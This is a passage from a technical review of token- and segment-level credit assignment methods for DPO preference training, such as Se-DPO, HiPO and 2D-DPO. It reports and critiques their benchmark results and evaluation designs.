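| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 31.7 | 31.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 25.9 | 26.7 | 27.0 |

The differences are consistent in direction, but those on Arena-Hard are well within the confidence intervals of about 2 points either way. The largest gain, on AlpacaEval 2 with Qwen, mostly makes up for a loss, because DPO had lowered the model's score from 30.7%.

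Sentences can also be the wrong unit. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, give the example "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect". The first clause is false but the whole sentence is true, so splitting at the comma would penalize a correct statement. Their method starts a new segment wherever a reward model's token scores change sharply. They express the choice of segments as a trade-off between two kinds of error:

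$$\text{error} = \underbrace{\sum_{k}\sum_{t \in S_k} (r_k - r_t)^2}_{\text{mixed segments}} + \underbrace{K c^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

$S_k$ is segment $k$, with reward $r_k$, and $r_t$ is the reward token $t$ should get. The first term grows when a segment mixes good and bad tokens. The second term grows with the number of segments $K$, because each reward adds noise of size $c^2$.

The segment rewards then decide which text to train on. For a baseline $b$, the mask is

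$$M_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \text{ is in the chosen response and } r_k > b \\ 1 & \text{if } k \text{ is in the rejected response and } r_k \le b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The DPO loss skips segments with a mask of zero. With a good reward model, the correct step "60×3=180" in the failed train response would have a mask of zero and receive no direct penalty.

On twelve tests with Qwen2-7B, the mask raised DPO's average from 80.3% to 81.1%. Most of that gain comes from BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. DPO had lowered the model's BBH score from 84.6% to 79.1%, while the masked version scored 85.3%. Without BBH, the average gain is about a third of a point. The mask may have prevented some damage from DPO, but these results are weak evidence that it found the right segments.

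### Separate losses for parts of a response

*HiPO* divides each response into a restated question, the reasoning and the answer. Each part has its own DPO loss, and so does the complete response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HiPO}} = \sum_k w_k\,[-\log \sigma(m_k)]$$

The margin $m_k$ includes only the tokens in part $k$. In ordinary DPO, a large margin in the reasoning would weaken the training signal for the answer, because both share one sigmoid. HiPO avoids this by using a separate loss for each part.

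The best HiPO version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 90.1% on GSM8K, compared with 77.8% for DPO and 76.2% before training. However, HiPO trained on responses that GPT-4.1 had rewritten into the three parts, while the DPO baseline trained on the originals. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, and the improvement may come from GPT-4.1's text.

Comparisons between HiPO's own versions are better controlled, because they all use the rewritten responses. Training Qwen on the restated question alone raised its average over five mathematics tests by 4.5 points, while training on the answer alone lowered it by 6.3. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same two versions lowered the average by 2.0 and 2.1 points, respectively. Training on the reasoning raised it by 1.6, but that gain came entirely from an 11-point rise on AIME24, a contest with only 30 problems. Which part is best to emphasize therefore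 seems to depend on the model, although training only on the answer hurt both.

### Weights that change during training

A token that matters early in training may matter less later. In *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026), only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by credit early in training were still in the top fifth at the end, compared with 20% by chance.

Their argument for how to set the weights treats each implicit reward $\hat r_t$ as a noisy measurement of a true reward. To preserve a fixed amount of signal with the least noise, the weight should be proportional to the size of the true reward divided by the variance of the noise. Neither is known, so they use $|\hat r_t|$ for the first. For the second they use the entropy $H_t$ of the reference policy's prediction, which is high when the reference policy is unsure what to write. A small network $f$ combines the two into a credit $c_t$,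 rescaled to average 1 over each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Se-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in y_w} c_t\, \hat r_t - \sum_{t \in y_l} c_t\, \hat r_t\Big), \qquad c_t \propto f(|\hat r_t|, H_t)$$

Zhao and colleagues describe a high credit as a smaller $\beta$ at that token, which would let the policy drift further there. But their loss multiplies the token's log ratio by the credit, and in their derivation a token's reward is its own $\beta$ times its log ratio, so a higher credit acts as a larger $\beta$. The credits are therefore better seen as practical weights than as the solution to the stated problem.

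The main comparison is between credit that changes throughout training and a static version, computed once early in training and then frozen. PairRM and ArmoRM are the preference models that labeled the pairs. The figures are win rates.

| Model and labels | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | Static | Evolving | Arena-Hard: DPO | Static | Evolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 41.7 | 42.3 | 47.2 | 30.4 | 31.2 | 42.6 |
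| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 | 41.2 | 50.6 | 36.2 | 38.3 | 43.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 | 30.1 | 34.2 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 28.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 | 41.2 | 44.4 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 29.6 |

Evolving credit wins every comparison, by a wide margin on the 8-billion-parameter model. With ArmoRM labels, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate also rose, from 38.2% with DPO to 47.4%, so longer answers don't explain the gain. But the same model's average rating on MT-Bench, another chat test, fell from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10. With PairRM labels, the average was 7.4, and the model scored only 3.9 on mathematics and 4.6 on coding.

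The static version is also a weak baseline because it freezes the credit after about 4% of training, when the implicit rewards are still small and noisy. A stronger test would take the credit from the end of a finished run and keep it fixed throughout a new run. If that did as well as evolving credit, the benefit would come from better estimates and not from updating them.

Weighting tokens by how much their probabilities have changed also risks circularity, because the tokens with the most weight will then change even more. In the spliced train pair, the probability of the inconsistent "90" has much more room to rise than that of the corrected "80", so "90" could get more credit.

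### How the methods test where credit lands

Most of the evidence is benchmark scores, which can improve without better credit assignment. Changing the weights also changes the effective size of the updates and the length of the answers.

Heat maps show more directly where a method assigns reward, but usually for very few examples. Zhou and colleagues show three. In one, where the correct answer is "one dog", DPO gives a wrong answer a positive reward and T-REG gives it a negative one. *2D-DPO* compares four reward models on a single response. Such examples can't provide an error rate, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they knew of no benchmark for token-level rewards.

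Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. In the *2D-DPO* experiments, it rose fastest and reached its highest level with 2D-DPO. But even on held-out pairs, it depends only on each response's total reward. Graders A and B would both score 100% on the two-token example, although they assign the reward to different tokens.

Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which implicit rewards gave too much weight to punctuation and line breaks. They suggest that this happens early in training, because the ranking of tokens later stabilizes. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, and its agreement with the final ranking necessarily rises as training nears its end.

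Planted errors make a better test because their positions are known. Rafailov and colleagues replaced details in a summary with false ones and found that the implicit rewards changed mainly at those details, but this was again a single example.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, ran a related test on nearly identical sentences. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a profile of a user, such as "vegetarian", and compared its log probabilities with those under an empty profile. They then swapped one word, such as "chicken" for "tofu", and measured how much the effect of the profile changed at each position:

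$$D_j = \left| \log \frac{\pi_{\text{profile}}(a_j)}{\pi_{\text{empty}}(a_j)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{profile}}(a'_j)}{\pi_{\text{empty}}(a'_j)} \right|$$

Here $a_j$ and $a'_j$ are the tokens at position $j$ in the two sentences, each scored after its own prefix. The largest changes were at the swapped words. The change at "chicken" and "tofu" was 2.69 standard deviations above the sentence's average, and the change at "spaghetti" and "pancakes", for a user whose profile included "morning", was 4.26 above it.

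The policies differ only in their prompts, so the results don't establish that DPO training assigns credit correctly. The design also favours the swapped position, because the two sentences have different words there and the same words at every later position. Swapping words unrelated to the profile, such as "friends" for "colleagues", would show how much of the effect comes simply from the words being different.

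Researchers could test DPO models on a larger scale with ProcessBench, in which people have marked the first error in thousands of solutions. They could add up the implicit rewards in each step and count how often the marked step has the lowest total. The reference policy's log probabilities would be a useful baseline, because a wrong step may stand out simply by being unlikely.

### Weighting compared with editing

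Weighting leaves the text of each response unchanged, so the response stays internally consistent. For example, the chosen answer "The train covers 180 km, then 80 km, so it goes 260 km in all" still ends in a sum that follows from its earlier numbers. Weighting also works on existing preference data and adds little training time. Se-DPO took about 7% longer than DPO to train the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

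The drawback is that the two responses have different prefixes after they diverge. In a single-step pair, the chosen "80" and the rejected "90" both follow "40×2=", so their effects on that prediction add up. In two whole responses, the update from the chosen one applies after "180 km, then" and the update from the rejected one applies after "40×2=". Larger weights strengthen both updates, but whether they reinforce each other depends on how the network generalizes between the two contexts. 2D-DPO has a similar difficulty because it can pair sentences about different things.

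Different prefixes also complicate the mathematics. When $\beta$ varies by position, Zhao and colleagues' derivation leaves a normalizing term that depends on the prefix and so no longer cancels between the responses, and they treat their loss as an approximation. The problem would disappear if each token's weight depended only on its prefix and the derivation included the soft value of what follows, because the values would telescope again. But Se-DPO's weights depend on the token itself, and 2D-DPO's depend on the whole sentence.

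Choosing the wrong segment probably does less harm with weights than with edits, because a misplaced weight leaves the pair's other differences in the loss. But weighting can't supply a missing correction. If both responses contain the wrong product, weighting it more heavily can at most make it less likely, and only an edit or a new sample can provide the right one. The two approaches also combine well in principle, since an edit identifies the changed tokens that RLHF-V and DPO-BMC then weight more heavily.
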